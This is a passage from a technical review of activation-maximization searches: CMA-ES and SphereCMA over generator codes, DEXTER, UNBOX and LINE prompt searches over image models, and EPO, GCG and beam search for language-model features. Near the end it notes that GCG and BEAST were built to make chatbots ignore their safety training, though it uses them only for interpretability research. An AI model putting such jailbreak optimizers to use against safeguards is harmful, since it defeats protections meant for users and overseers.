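cos θ ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + dσ²).

At the start, m is zero and the angle is 90 degrees. By the end of the benchmark runs, ‖m‖ had grown to about 395 and σ had fallen from 3.0 to 2.31. The formula then gives 29 degrees, which matches the 0.50 radians (29 degrees) that Wang and Ponce measured. If σ had stayed at 3.0, the angle would still have shrunk to 36 degrees, so nearly all the shrinkage comes from the longer codes rather than the step-size rule in CMA-ES.

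The codes lengthen because the search is partly a random walk. In thousands of dimensions, successive random moves are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and ‖m‖² grows in proportion to the number of generations. Searches guided by pure noise produced codes with an average length of 391, almost the same as the 395 for real units, so a longer code does not show that the search has found anything.

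Plots of the search's path can also suggest steady progress where there is none. Researchers often plot this path with principal component analysis, along the few directions in which it varies most. For CMA-ES, the plots show smooth cosine waves, with over 60% of the variation in one direction and nearly 90% in five. Wang and Ponce found the same waves in searches driven by noise. Rising scores on noise-free targets, or on repeated measurements of noisy ones, are better evidence of progress.

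### SphereCMA

SphereCMA drops the covariance matrix and controls the angle directly. Every code has a length of 300, so all its candidates lie on a sphere. In each generation, the program takes a weighted average of the better half of the codes and rescales it to length 300. It then moves the center of the search toward this point along the surface, going 50% beyond it. To make each new code, it draws a random direction v perpendicular to the center m, and computes

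z = 300 (m̂ cos μ + v̂ sin μ),

where the hats mean that each vector is scaled to length 1. The angle μ shrinks on a fixed schedule. The center itself joins the next generation, which gives it a chance to be scored.

Without noise, SphereCMA with exponential decay had the highest average activation in all seven layers, and the overall difference from each version of CMA-ES was significant. Its codes were shorter than those of CMA-ES, which had typically reached a length of 395. Long codes add contrast, which accounts for some of the activation CMA-ES achieves, but SphereCMA's result shows that contrast alone doesn't determine how well a search does.

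SphereCMA's performance depends as much on its decay schedule as on searching over a sphere. With inverse decay, its average without noise fell from 0.860 to 0.739, hardly better than ordinary CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce tuned both schedules automatically, and a schedule that suits 75 generations may decay too fast or too slowly for a run of a different length.

With noise, SphereCMA's advantage mostly disappeared. At α = 0.2, no version of CMA-ES differed significantly from SphereCMA, and at α = 0.5 the diagonal version was significantly better than SphereCMA (p = 0.002). Under low noise, the diagonal version averaged 0.556 and SphereCMA 0.527, so the paper's figures don't support the claim on Wang's project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, that SphereCMA is also the best optimizer under low noise.

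Wang and Ponce don't know why ordinary CMA-ES tolerates noise better, but the fixed schedule is a plausible reason. As the angle shrinks, the images become more alike, and so do their true scores. Noise then determines more of the ranking, but the schedule keeps shrinking the angle even if the search hasn't reached a good region.

### Newer generators

These results may not carry over to other generators. In BigGAN and StyleGAN, two later image generators, scaling a code changes what the picture shows as well as its contrast. Fixing the code's length would exclude some pictures, so Wang and Ponce recommend varying it during the search. But if CMA-ES is left unconstrained, the random walk makes the codes longer and biases the search toward the images that long codes produce.

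Wang and Ponce give one reason to search on a sphere that depends on how generators are trained. Many are trained on codes drawn from a standard Gaussian, and nearly all such codes have lengths close to √d, where d is the number of values in a code. These generators have therefore seen almost no training codes far from that length. The argument fits Wang and Ponce's own generator poorly, because it was trained on CaffeNet's activations instead of Gaussian codes. Its codes have 4,096 values, so √d is 64, far below the length of 300 they used to get high contrast. The argument fits diffusion models better, because they start from Gaussian noise.

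A brief literature search found no benchmark since 2022 that compares optimizers for activating network units through newer generators, although one may exist. The closest comparison is Li and colleagues' test of MindPilot against CMA-ES on simulated EEG.

Related work on diffusion models optimizes ratings of the finished image. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) searches for the starting noise x that maximizes R(F(x)), where F is the image model and R is a reward model that rates its output. This has the same form as maximizing a unit's activation through a generator, and it also assumes a strict limit on queries. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method, BREAD, substantially raised an image's score in a few queries. The score came from ImageReward, a model trained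 on 137,000 expert comparisons to predict which images people prefer. Either method could in principle use a unit's activation as its score. But a reward model's score depends on the overall quality of a picture, while a unit may be inactive for almost every picture, so these results can't show which optimizer is best for units.

A diffusion model can also add noise, because the same prompt or embedding gives a different picture when the random seed changes. Chen and colleagues kept one seed throughout each NeuroVolve search, so that differences between pictures came mainly from the embedding. Fixing the seed also lets CMA-ES rank candidates more fairly.

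### Settings for clean and noisy scores

The following settings are starting points for the 4,096-number generator and a budget of about 3,000 images.

| Choice | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SphereCMA with exponential decay, or full or Cholesky CMA-ES | Cholesky or diagonal CMA-ES |
| Images per generation | 28 to 40 | 40 or more |
| Starting step size for CMA-ES | 3.0 | 3.0, or larger if noise hides the differences between images |
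| When to stop | The best score has stopped rising | The average score of recent generations has stopped rising |

For clean scores from an early or middle layer, the diagonal version is a reasonable alternative that needs much less computation. Run time matters less when the target is slow. A recording session with a monkey typically takes 20 to 40 minutes, so even the full version's 97 seconds would add little. For noisy recordings, the diagonal version did best in simulation, but the Cholesky version is better supported because Wang and Ponce tested it on real neurons.

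Neither of their benchmarks included the finite-difference method or NES, which had beaten the genetic algorithm on clean class scores in Xiao and Kreiman's tests. For clean class scores, a gradient estimate is worth testing alongside CMA-ES on a few units before choosing between them.

Hansen's default population size is λ = 4 + 3 ln d, rounded down, which gives 28 for this generator. He advises against going lower. A larger population makes the search more robust and less likely to settle on a minor peak, but leaves fewer generations. With 3,000 images, a population of 40 allows 75 generations, and a population of 200 allows only 15.

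When evaluations are noisy, a larger population helps because the new mean averages over more codes. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2024) estimates that, on a simple bowl-shaped function, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update grows in proportion to λ/d, the population size divided by the number of dimensions. Alternatively, one can keep the population small and lower the learning rates whenever this ratio is poor, an adjustment the paper's algorithm makes automatically. The paper's experiments on population size used 30-dimensional functions, so the benefit in 4,096 dimensions is uncertain.

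**Step size.** If a generator's codes have a known useful range, Hansen suggests setting the initial step size σ to 0.3 times the width of that range. The first generation is worth checking before running the rest of the search. If the images are nearly identical, σ is too small, and if none of them activate the unit, the ranking contains no information. Hansen treats equal scores across a generation as a reason to stop and reconsider how the score is defined.

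The automatic step-size rule can fail when scores are very noisy, because random rankings produce moves that don't build up in any direction. One remedy is to test codes far from the mean, so that the larger differences between images stand out more clearly from the noise, but keep the mean's steps short by moving it only part of the way toward the best codes.

If the codes must stay within a range, clipping alone can make the step size grow without limit or shrink too soon. Hansen suggests scoring the clipped code and subtracting a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the original. The optimizer then continues with the original code.

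**Stopping.** The usual automatic rules are of little use here. One of Hansen's stops the search when the best score hasn't changed for 10 + 30d/λ generations, which is over 3,000 here. A run lasts only 75 generations, so the researcher has to set a limit. A simple rule is to stop when the median score of the last ten generations is no higher than that of the ten before. In their monkey experiments, Wang and Ponce stopped after 20 to 80 generations, when the response had leveled off or had never risen.

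If a search with noise-free scores levels off early, Hansen recommends restarting from a new point with a larger population. If the scores are noisy, it is better to use some of the remaining evaluations to show the best few images again, because the highest single score is partly luck.

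## Searching over written descriptions of images

Text-to-image models make it possible to search over sentences instead of codes. The program writes a sentence, the image model generates an image from it, and the target network scores the image. The search returns words as well as an image, which helps when the image alone is ambiguous.

Sentences, however, are harder to improve in small steps than codes are, because a search can raise a number in a code by 0.1 but can only swap a word like "dog" for another. Researchers at the University of Catania and their collaborators have written two programs that handle this differently. DEXTER (2025) chooses words using gradients, while UNBOX (2026) uses suggestions from a language model and needs no gradients.

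### DEXTER: choosing words with gradients

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence with gaps, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and searches for the words that produce the highest activation in a chosen class or neuron. Each step of the search works as follows.

1. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, reads the sentence along with an extra vector of 768 numbers, the soft prompt. For each gap, it gives a score to every one of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
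2. The program picks a token for each gap with a Gumbel-softmax, a form of random choice that still lets derivatives pass through it.
3. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence.
4. The target network scores the picture.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score back through the target network, Stable Diffusion and BERT to the soft prompt. The program adjusts the soft prompt and leaves all the networks' weights fixed.

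The path is long, and the gradient reaching the soft prompt was so small that the search slowed down or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues added a second signal. For each gap, the program stores the word whose pictures have had the best average score so far, and it trains the soft prompt so that BERT picks that word more often. This signal passes through BERT but not through Stable Diffusion or the target network, and the program needs only scores to select the word.

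Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of these, the classifier's five most important internal features were all incidental to the object, such as its usual background. For "dogsled", none of the five included a sled. For the other 15 classes, such as "lion" and "umbrella", all five features belonged to the object. For each class, they generated 100 images from the final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class.

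| Prompt | Hits per 100, incidental features | Hits per 100, object features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43 | 86 | 65 |
| DEXTER without remembered words | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| DEXTER with remembered words | 63 | 88 | 75 |

The remembered words accounted for most of the difference. Carnemolla and colleagues do not report testing the remembered words alone, so it is unclear how much the gradient through Stable Diffusion contributes. The table also shows that naming the class works almost as well as the search when the classifier recognizes the object itself, but the search finds better prompts for classes that the classifier recognizes by something other than the object.

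DEXTER needs the target network's weights, and every part of the chain has to be differentiable. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINE* that this uses a lot of memory and often limits such methods to older image models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### UNBOX: replacing the gradient with suggestions

UNBOX, which Carnemolla and colleagues published in March 2026, needs only the probability that a classifier gives to the target class. After each picture, a language model rewrites the prompt in two roles, or "agents", each with its own fixed instructions. The feedback agent suggests a change, and the updating agent makes it.

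1. An image model, FLUX.1-schnell, draws the current prompt. The first prompt is "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class, s_t, where t is the number of the step.
3. The program calculates the trend, T_t = s_t − s̄_{t−1}, where s̄ is a moving average of the earlier probabilities. It counts the trend as up, down or flat.
4. It calculates the intensity, I_t = max(0, 0.01 − s_t), which is the gap that remains before the probability reaches 0.01. A large gap calls for a strong change to the prompt, and a small gap for a moderate or "micro" one.
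5. It looks up a stock phrase for this combination of trend and intensity. If the probability has risen but is still below 0.001, for example, the phrase recommends strong variations in the subject and context.
6. The feedback agent reads the prompt, the stock phrase and some stored results from earlier steps, and writes a suggestion.
7. The updating agent applies the suggestion and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

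The program repeats these steps until the classifier has chosen the target class for ten pictures in a row, or until it has taken 1,000 steps.

The moving average follows the rule

s̄_{t−1} = α s_{t−1} + (1 − α) s̄_{t−2},

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest probability gets. Carnemolla and colleagues don't give its value.

The intensity falls to zero once the probability reaches 0.01, which is ten times the average of 0.001 in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Above 0.01 the intensity stays at zero, so the feedback agent can judge whether the prompt is getting better only from the trend.

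Here is an example for the class "dogsled". All the prompts and numbers are invented, including α = 0.5.

| Step | Prompt | Probability | Moving average of earlier steps | Trend | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a picture of a random object | 0.0002 | none | none | 0.0098 |
| 1 | a brown dog running in snow | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | +0.0040 (up) | 0.0058 |
| 2 | two huskies in harness running in snow | 0.3100 | 0.0022 | +0.3078 (up) | 0 |
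| 3 | two huskies in harness resting in snow | 0.1800 | 0.1561 | +0.0239 (up) | 0 |

At step 0 there is no earlier score, so the stock phrase specifies a single centered subject and small changes to find out what helps. In this example, the language model tries a dog in the snow, by luck. The probability rises, and the next phrase specifies a moderate change. The feedback agent suggests sled dogs in harness, and the probability jumps to 0.31.

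At step 3, the dogs are resting instead of running, and the probability falls to 0.18. But the moving average is only 0.1561, because it still includes the low scores from the first two steps. The program therefore counts the trend as up, and the feedback agent receives a phrase that encourages it to continue in the same direction. With α = 0.9, the average would have been 0.279, and the program would have counted the trend as down.

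### Stores of good prompts and words

The loop always moves on to the new prompt, even if the score has just fallen. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it has no selection step, so a good prompt could easily be lost. To prevent this, the program stores every prompt that reaches a probability of 0.01 and shows the best ones to the feedback agent.

The program also tests the individual words of each stored prompt. It skips words such as "the" and "with", generates an image from each remaining word alone, and records the probability of the target class. In the invented example, the scores might be 0.12 for "huskies", 0.03 for "harness", 0.0006 for "snow" and 0.0003 for "running". The program keeps the five best words so far, and the five it has at the end of the search are the description of the class.

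This makes it easy to see which word matters, but it can miss combinations. For example, "horizontal bar" is one of the 30 ImageNet classes, but "bar" alone may well produce a picture of a pub. A classifier that responds only to two things together, such as a dog and a harness, could give each word a low score.

Carnemolla and colleagues added a separate store of the last ten prompts and the suggestions that followed them, so that the feedback agent would not return to ideas it had just rejected.

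UNBOX draws only one picture per prompt, so each score depends partly on chance. With DEXTER's final prompt for "volleyball", for example, the classifier recognized a volleyball in about 55 of every 100 pictures. DEXTER used a different image model, but UNBOX's score could similarly change between steps because of the random seed instead of the new wording. Averaging scores over several pictures per prompt would make the trend more reliable, but would take more time and queries.

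### Whether written feedback works like a gradient

UNBOX takes the idea of written feedback from *TextGrad* (2024), a software library that imitates backpropagation with text. A language model criticizes the final output of a chain of steps, then works backward, writing feedback on what each earlier step should have produced. Carnemolla and colleagues say that such feedback can approximate a gradient. This comparison implies that the feedback reliably indicates which change will raise the score, but there is some evidence against that.

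Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used written feedback to improve the instructions given to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for answering difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic problems with made-up operations. In some runs, they deliberately put wrong answers in the feedback. If the feedback worked like a gradient, these runs should have produced much worse instructions, but the researchers found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks. The main comparisons had 30 runs per setting, too few to reliably detect anything but a large drop.

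They explain that the feedback mostly led to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. This raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often.

These experiments involved no images, and general advice is probably less useful for UNBOX. A centered subject in good light may help the classifier recognize many classes, but it won't make the classifier label a vase as a dogsled. Even so, the feedback agent is better understood as a source of informed guesses than as a substitute for a derivative, because the language model proposes a change based on what it knows about the world, and only the next query shows whether the change helped.

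A useful control for UNBOX would be to give its feedback agent random trends, much as Li and colleagues gave MindPilot random guidance. Carnemolla and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much the trend contributes beyond the language model's own guesses, which need separate controls.

### Tests on 30 ImageNet classes

Carnemolla and colleagues ran UNBOX on the same 30 classes as DEXTER, with the classifiers ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They compared UNBOX's five words for each class with the class name, frequent keywords from captions of 100 training images, and validation photographs of the class.

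They also tested DEXTER and two programs, CLIPDissect and WWW, that choose words for neurons based on how the neurons respond to a collection of photographs. In each table cell, the first score is for ResNet50 and the second is for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Access needed | Class names (label fidelity) | Training-image keywords | Validation photographs (visual grounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
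| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

Carnemolla and colleagues mostly describe label fidelity as a similarity between two texts, but once call it an accuracy. The scores fit an accuracy much better. Random words score 0.03, about what guessing among 30 classes would give (1/30 = 0.033). CLIPDissect and WWW give the same result every time, and their label fidelity scores are all multiples of 1/30 after rounding (0.77 is 23/30 and 0.27 is 8/30). The metric therefore seems to be the share of classes whose five words are closer to the correct class name than to any of the other 29.

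On this reading, UNBOX's words pointed to the right class for about 19 of the 30 classes on ResNet50, compared with 23 for CLIPDissect. On ViT-B/16, the counts were about 15 for UNBOX and 8 for CLIPDissect. UNBOX's ResNet50 score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs, or nearly three classes, so its lead of about one class over WWW could easily be due to chance. Its lead over CLIPDissect on ViT-B/16 is more convincing.

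CLIPDissect and WWW describe single neurons, so to compare them with UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues had to assemble a description of each class. They combined the words for four neurons in the layer before the output with the word for the class output. Choosing the neurons differently might have raised or lowered these programs' scores, particularly on the transformer.

UNBOX did less well on visual grounding, scoring 0.56 and 0.43. The correct class names score 0.90 on this test, so UNBOX's words leave out a lot. Carnemolla and colleagues write that UNBOX "nearly closes the gap" with WWW on ResNet50, but the gap is 0.10, and on the transformer it is 0.20. The test favors CLIPDissect and WWW, though, because both had already used the validation photographs to choose their words.

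Matching the class name is also an imperfect goal for a program meant to reveal what a classifier has learned. For "snorkel", UNBOX found that ResNet50 often responds to water, waves and sea animals. In ViT-B/16, the "space bar" output responded to scenes of typing even when the key wasn't visible, and the "library" output responded to classrooms and notice boards. If the classifier uses these cues, "water" is a good description of its snorkel output, but that description is likely to lower the fidelity score.

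Carnemolla and colleagues make this point and argue that a low score may reflect a bias in the classifier. That is reasonable, but a failed search would also give a low score. The three tests of UNBOX measure only what the words mean, not how strongly their pictures activate the class. A more direct test would be to generate new pictures from the final words and count how many the classifier assigns to the target class, as Carnemolla and colleagues did for DEXTER.

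To find out which parts of UNBOX matter, they removed some of them and repeated the tests on 10 classes.

| Parts in use | Class names | Training-image keywords | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trend and intensity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trend, intensity, and stores of good prompts and words | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Adding the stores raised the number of correctly matched class names from five to nine. This supports the idea that remembering high-scoring words is important, as it was in DEXTER. The table has no row for the stores without the intensity, so it can't show whether the intensity is still useful once the stores are added. The full program scored much higher on these ten classes than on the 30, which suggests that the ten were easier than average.

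### Finding shortcuts in bird and face classifiers

Carnemolla and colleagues also used UNBOX to look for misleading cues in two standard datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can get high accuracy by using the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and few of the blond people are men.

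The important measure in both cases is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Ordinary training gives an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%.

The search starts from "a picture of a bird" or a similar prompt for faces, assuming that an auditor knows roughly what the classifier is for. Whenever the classifier gives a picture a high probability, a model that can describe images lists five details from it. The program then ranks the details by how often they appear. This produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

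To test whether the words were useful, Carnemolla and colleagues used them to retrain the classifiers. They first used CLIP to compare every training image with the words for each class. If a picture of a landbird matched the waterbird words better than the landbird words, for example, they put it in a separate group of exceptions. They then trained with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest error.

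| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| DRO with the true groups | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DRO with DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| DRO with UNBOX's words | 88.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 90.9% |

UNBOX's words were nearly as useful as the true group labels on Waterbirds and about as useful on CelebA, although average accuracy fell on both datasets. The search needs neither weights nor data, which is how Carnemolla and colleagues mark UNBOX in their results table, but the retraining uses the training images and their class labels. Someone who can only query a company's API could discover the shortcut but could not retrain the company's classifier.

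The results also can't show that the words were especially precise. DEXTER's words for landbirds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and they worked at least as well as UNBOX's. Any words that roughly separate land from water might be enough to sort the images, including ones a person guessed after looking at a few pictures.

### What a search costs

A full UNBOX search takes about 4.2 hours per class (1,000 steps of 15 seconds) on two H100 GPUs, or about 8.3 GPU-hours. One GPU generates the images and runs the classifier, and the other runs gpt-oss-120b, the language model behind both agents. DEXTER takes about ten minutes on three H100s, or about half a GPU-hour.

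If each run took the full 4.2 hours, one run for each of the 30 test classes would take 125 hours, or a little over five days. All 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 174 days on the same machine. These are upper limits, because many runs may stop early after ten successes in a row.

Early stopping saves more time when the classifier recognizes the pictures more reliably. If the search has already found a good prompt and every new picture has the same independent chance of success, a 90% chance means it takes about 19 pictures on average to get ten successes in a row. With a 50% chance, the average is 2,046, which is more than the budget of 1,000 steps. Early stopping therefore helps most with classes that are easy to draw and recognize, and difficult classes will often use the whole budget.

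However, UNBOX needs few queries. It makes up to 1,000 for the prompts, plus one for each word it tests, while XDream's standard budget is 10,000. UNBOX's slow steps may be acceptable if an API charges by the query or limits the number per day.

### LINE: showing the language model a scoreboard

LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses a simpler loop to describe neurons inside a network. It needs the neuron's activations but not the network's weights or gradients. In each round, a language model receives a list of words and phrases with their scores and proposes a new phrase. An image model generates five images of that phrase, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a phrase that summarizes the top three, and the highest-scoring phrase on the list becomes the neuron's description.

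A scoreboard shows how much better one idea is than another, which the phrases "up" and "strong" do not. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score high and "seeds" scores low, the language model can infer that the neuron may respond to red fruit. Averaging over five pictures also makes each score less dependent on chance. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much smaller than UNBOX's.

LINE first measures the neuron's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then puts the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones on the scoreboard. For one neuron, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search then found "weightlifting", which scored higher.

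The language model suggested a phrase that beat the class names already on the list for only 25% of the neurons tested. This is another reason to score natural images first. When Zaigrajew and colleagues extended the search to 20 rounds, scores rose quickly for about five rounds and leveled off after about 15.

The winning phrases generally described the neurons well. Pictures of LINE's phrase activated the neuron more strongly than a random photograph 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIPDissect's words. This comparison favors LINE because the test uses the same image model as the search. LINE also ranked first overall in a test that used only photographs, but by a smaller margin.

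With the standard settings, LINE generates about 105 images per neuron: 50 for the starting list, 50 for the ten rounds and 5 for the summary. Generating them takes 88% of the computing time, so the easiest way to speed up the search is to use a faster image model. The scoreboard could hold class probabilities instead of activations, which would make LINE usable with an API. UNBOX and LINE have not been compared on the same targets, so it isn't clear whether numerical scores would improve UNBOX's results.

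### Patterns that words describe poorly

Carnemolla and colleagues give "howler monkey" as an example of a class that UNBOX handles badly. Many ImageNet photographs of this monkey show dense leaves, and the classifier seems to use subtle textures and shapes in them. UNBOX can write "dense green leaves" or "tangled branches in shadow", but it can't specify the exact pattern, so the image model fills in the details at random.

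The scores then do little to guide the search. Suppose one description of leaves gets a probability of 0.0003 and another gets 0.00035. The difference is smaller than 0.0001, so the program treats the score as unchanged. The feedback agent is instructed to try a different subject or setting after three steps without a change. The search may therefore abandon leaves, even though they were the right idea. Carnemolla and colleagues report that in such cases the search goes back and forth without settling on a description.

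Gradients would not solve this problem as long as the search is limited to words. *DEXTER* uses gradients to choose words, while an earlier method, DiffExplainer, uses them to adjust the numbers fed to the image model. In a study for *DEXTER*, 100 people compared pictures from the two methods. They more often found DiffExplainer's pictures similar to the target in shape, texture or color, and DEXTER's similar in meaning or context. For a unit that responds to texture, a search over a generator's codes is a better choice.

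Sentences are also poor at specifying position and size, which matters because many neurons in the visual cortex respond only to a small part of the image. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) addresses this for neurons in two areas of the monkey visual system, V1 and V4. A language model turns a hypothesis about what a neuron detects into several prompts, and an image model generates pictures from them. The method then adjusts the pictures spatially to raise the predicted response. For the neurons shown as examples, the pictures produced responses at the extremes of the range for ImageNet photographs. These responses were predicted by a computer model of the neurons, so they still need testing in an animal.

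The language model and the image model must also cover the subject. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that this may rule out specialized fields such as medical scans and satellite images. A starting list can also limit the search. One feature they studied responded to graduation clothes, but none of the ImageNet class names on its scoreboard related to graduation, and LINE never found the concept.

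## Searching over text to activate a unit in a language model

When the target unit is in a language model, the text is the input itself rather than a description of an image, so the search needs no image model. The researcher can also read the result directly. However, the search still has to swap whole tokens.

The target is often a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the output of a model's layer from a few active features out of many thousands. If x is the list of numbers the layer outputs at a given token, the activation of feature i is roughly max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's weights and bias. An SAE feature tends to respond to one topic, word or style, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

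Many of these experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with a public set of SAEs. For each feature, the website Neuronpedia lists the texts that activated it most strongly in a large sample, and these texts serve as the baseline.

### Why the gradient can only suggest tokens

Each token's vector is a row of the model's embedding matrix, E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (256,000 in Gemma 2). Gradient ascent on this vector usually ends at a vector that isn't a row of E, and Thompson and colleagues point out that replacing it with the nearest token's vector can give a low activation.

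The usual workaround writes token i as a one-hot vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying eᵢ by E gives row i, just as the lookup does, but multiplication has a derivative. Backpropagation can therefore compute a derivative for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. If g is the gradient with respect to the row at one position, the estimated gain from replacing token i with token j there is

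g · (Eⱼ − Eᵢ).

For a ten-token prompt, one backward pass gives about 2.56 million of these estimates.

The estimates can be badly wrong because they assume that the activation changes at a constant rate from one token to the other. Suppose each row of E has only one number, v, and the activation is v − v². The current token has v = 0, where the slope is 1. For tokens with v = 0.5 and v = 3, the estimated gains are 0.5 and 3, but the first swap raises the activation by only 0.25 and the second lowers it by 6.

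A search can therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, but it has to run the model on each candidate to see which swaps help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works this way. Researchers designed it in 2023 to find prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training, but it can also maximize an activation.

1. Run a backward pass on the current prompt and shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at each position, for example the top 512.
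2. Make a batch of new prompts, each of which swaps one token for a random choice from the shortlist.
3. Run a forward pass on every new prompt to measure its activation.
4. Keep the best prompt and repeat.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG has no reason to prefer readable text. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluency. For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximizes

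L_λ(t) = f(t) − λC(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. C is the average cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. In 12-token passages of ordinary text, C averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A value of 3.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token.

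The best λ varies from unit to unit, and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step, it makes 32 variants of every prompt using gradient-suggested swaps and scores all 256. For each λ, it then keeps the variant with the highest L_λ. The results trace a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which any prompt with higher activation is less fluent. The researcher can choose from this set after the search.

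The search often gets stuck, so every 30 steps EPO picks a random λ, keeps the best prompt for it and discards the others. The search can then spread out again from that prompt. A run of 300 steps scores 76,800 prompts, which took about 200 seconds on one GPU for Pythia-12B, the model that Thompson and colleagues studied.

The neuron studied most closely is in layer 10 and responds to phrases like "for example". The table shows the endings of some of the prompts from 60 runs.

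| End of prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ex. if | 6.29 | 3.49 |
| (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| %). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Prompts that combined several of these phrases, such as "ie for example", activated it especially strongly. Ordinary text would rarely contain such combinations. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

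The result of a single run depends heavily on its random starting prompt. Across the 60 runs, which differed only in that prompt, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so a researcher who ran EPO only once might have missed the pattern. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO again found higher activations than the dataset search, but Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what the prompts had in common.

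EPO's advantage over searching a dataset also depends on how much fluency the researcher will give up. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO found inputs with stronger activations when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

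Changing one token at a time also makes it hard to replace an important word that consists of two tokens. Replacing either token alone gives a broken word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation, so the search would have to replace both at once.

### Searching with forward passes only

A search can draw candidate tokens from the language model's own predictions, without a gradient. In beam search, the program keeps a fixed number of prompts. At each step, it extends every prompt with several tokens drawn from the model's next-token predictions, scores the results, and keeps the best ones. One forward pass gives both a prompt's activation and the predictions for its next token. BEAST, another method first developed to attack chatbots, uses this kind of beam search.

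For example, suppose an invented feature fires only for the word "lemon", and the program reads its activation at the last word of the prompt. If that word is "lemon", the activation is 4, plus 1 if the word just before it is also "lemon", and plus 3 if "sour" appears anywhere earlier. Otherwise, the activation is 0. The beam holds two prompts, and the search starts from "the" and "lemon".

| Step | Candidates and their activations | New beam |
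|---|---|---|
| Start | the (0), lemon (4) | the, lemon |
| Add a word at the end | the sour (0), the lemon (4), lemon juice (0), lemon lemon (5) | lemon lemon, the lemon |
| Add another word at the end | lemon lemon lemon (5), lemon lemon juice (0), the lemon tree (0), the lemon lemon (5) | lemon lemon lemon, the lemon lemon |

The search is now stuck at 5. It tried "the sour", but that prompt scored 0, so the search dropped it before it could add "lemon". Each new word also becomes the last word, so the only way to keep a high score is to add "lemon" again.

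Inserting words in the middle solves this problem. After the first addition, the beam contains "the lemon", and the program can insert "sour" to get "the sour lemon", which scores 7. "Sour" is a reasonable prediction after "the", and "lemon" stays at the end. *ADAPT* includes insertions in its beam search for this reason.

The program can also replace an existing token with one drawn from the model's predictions at that position, an operation called a logit swap. The new token usually fits the words before it but may not fit those after it.

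All of these searches depend on reaching "lemon". If the program starts from 5,000 random tokens out of 256,000, it has only a 2% chance of including any particular one. Related words may activate the feature weakly and lead the search toward "lemon", but if the feature fires for only one word, there may be no weak activations to follow.

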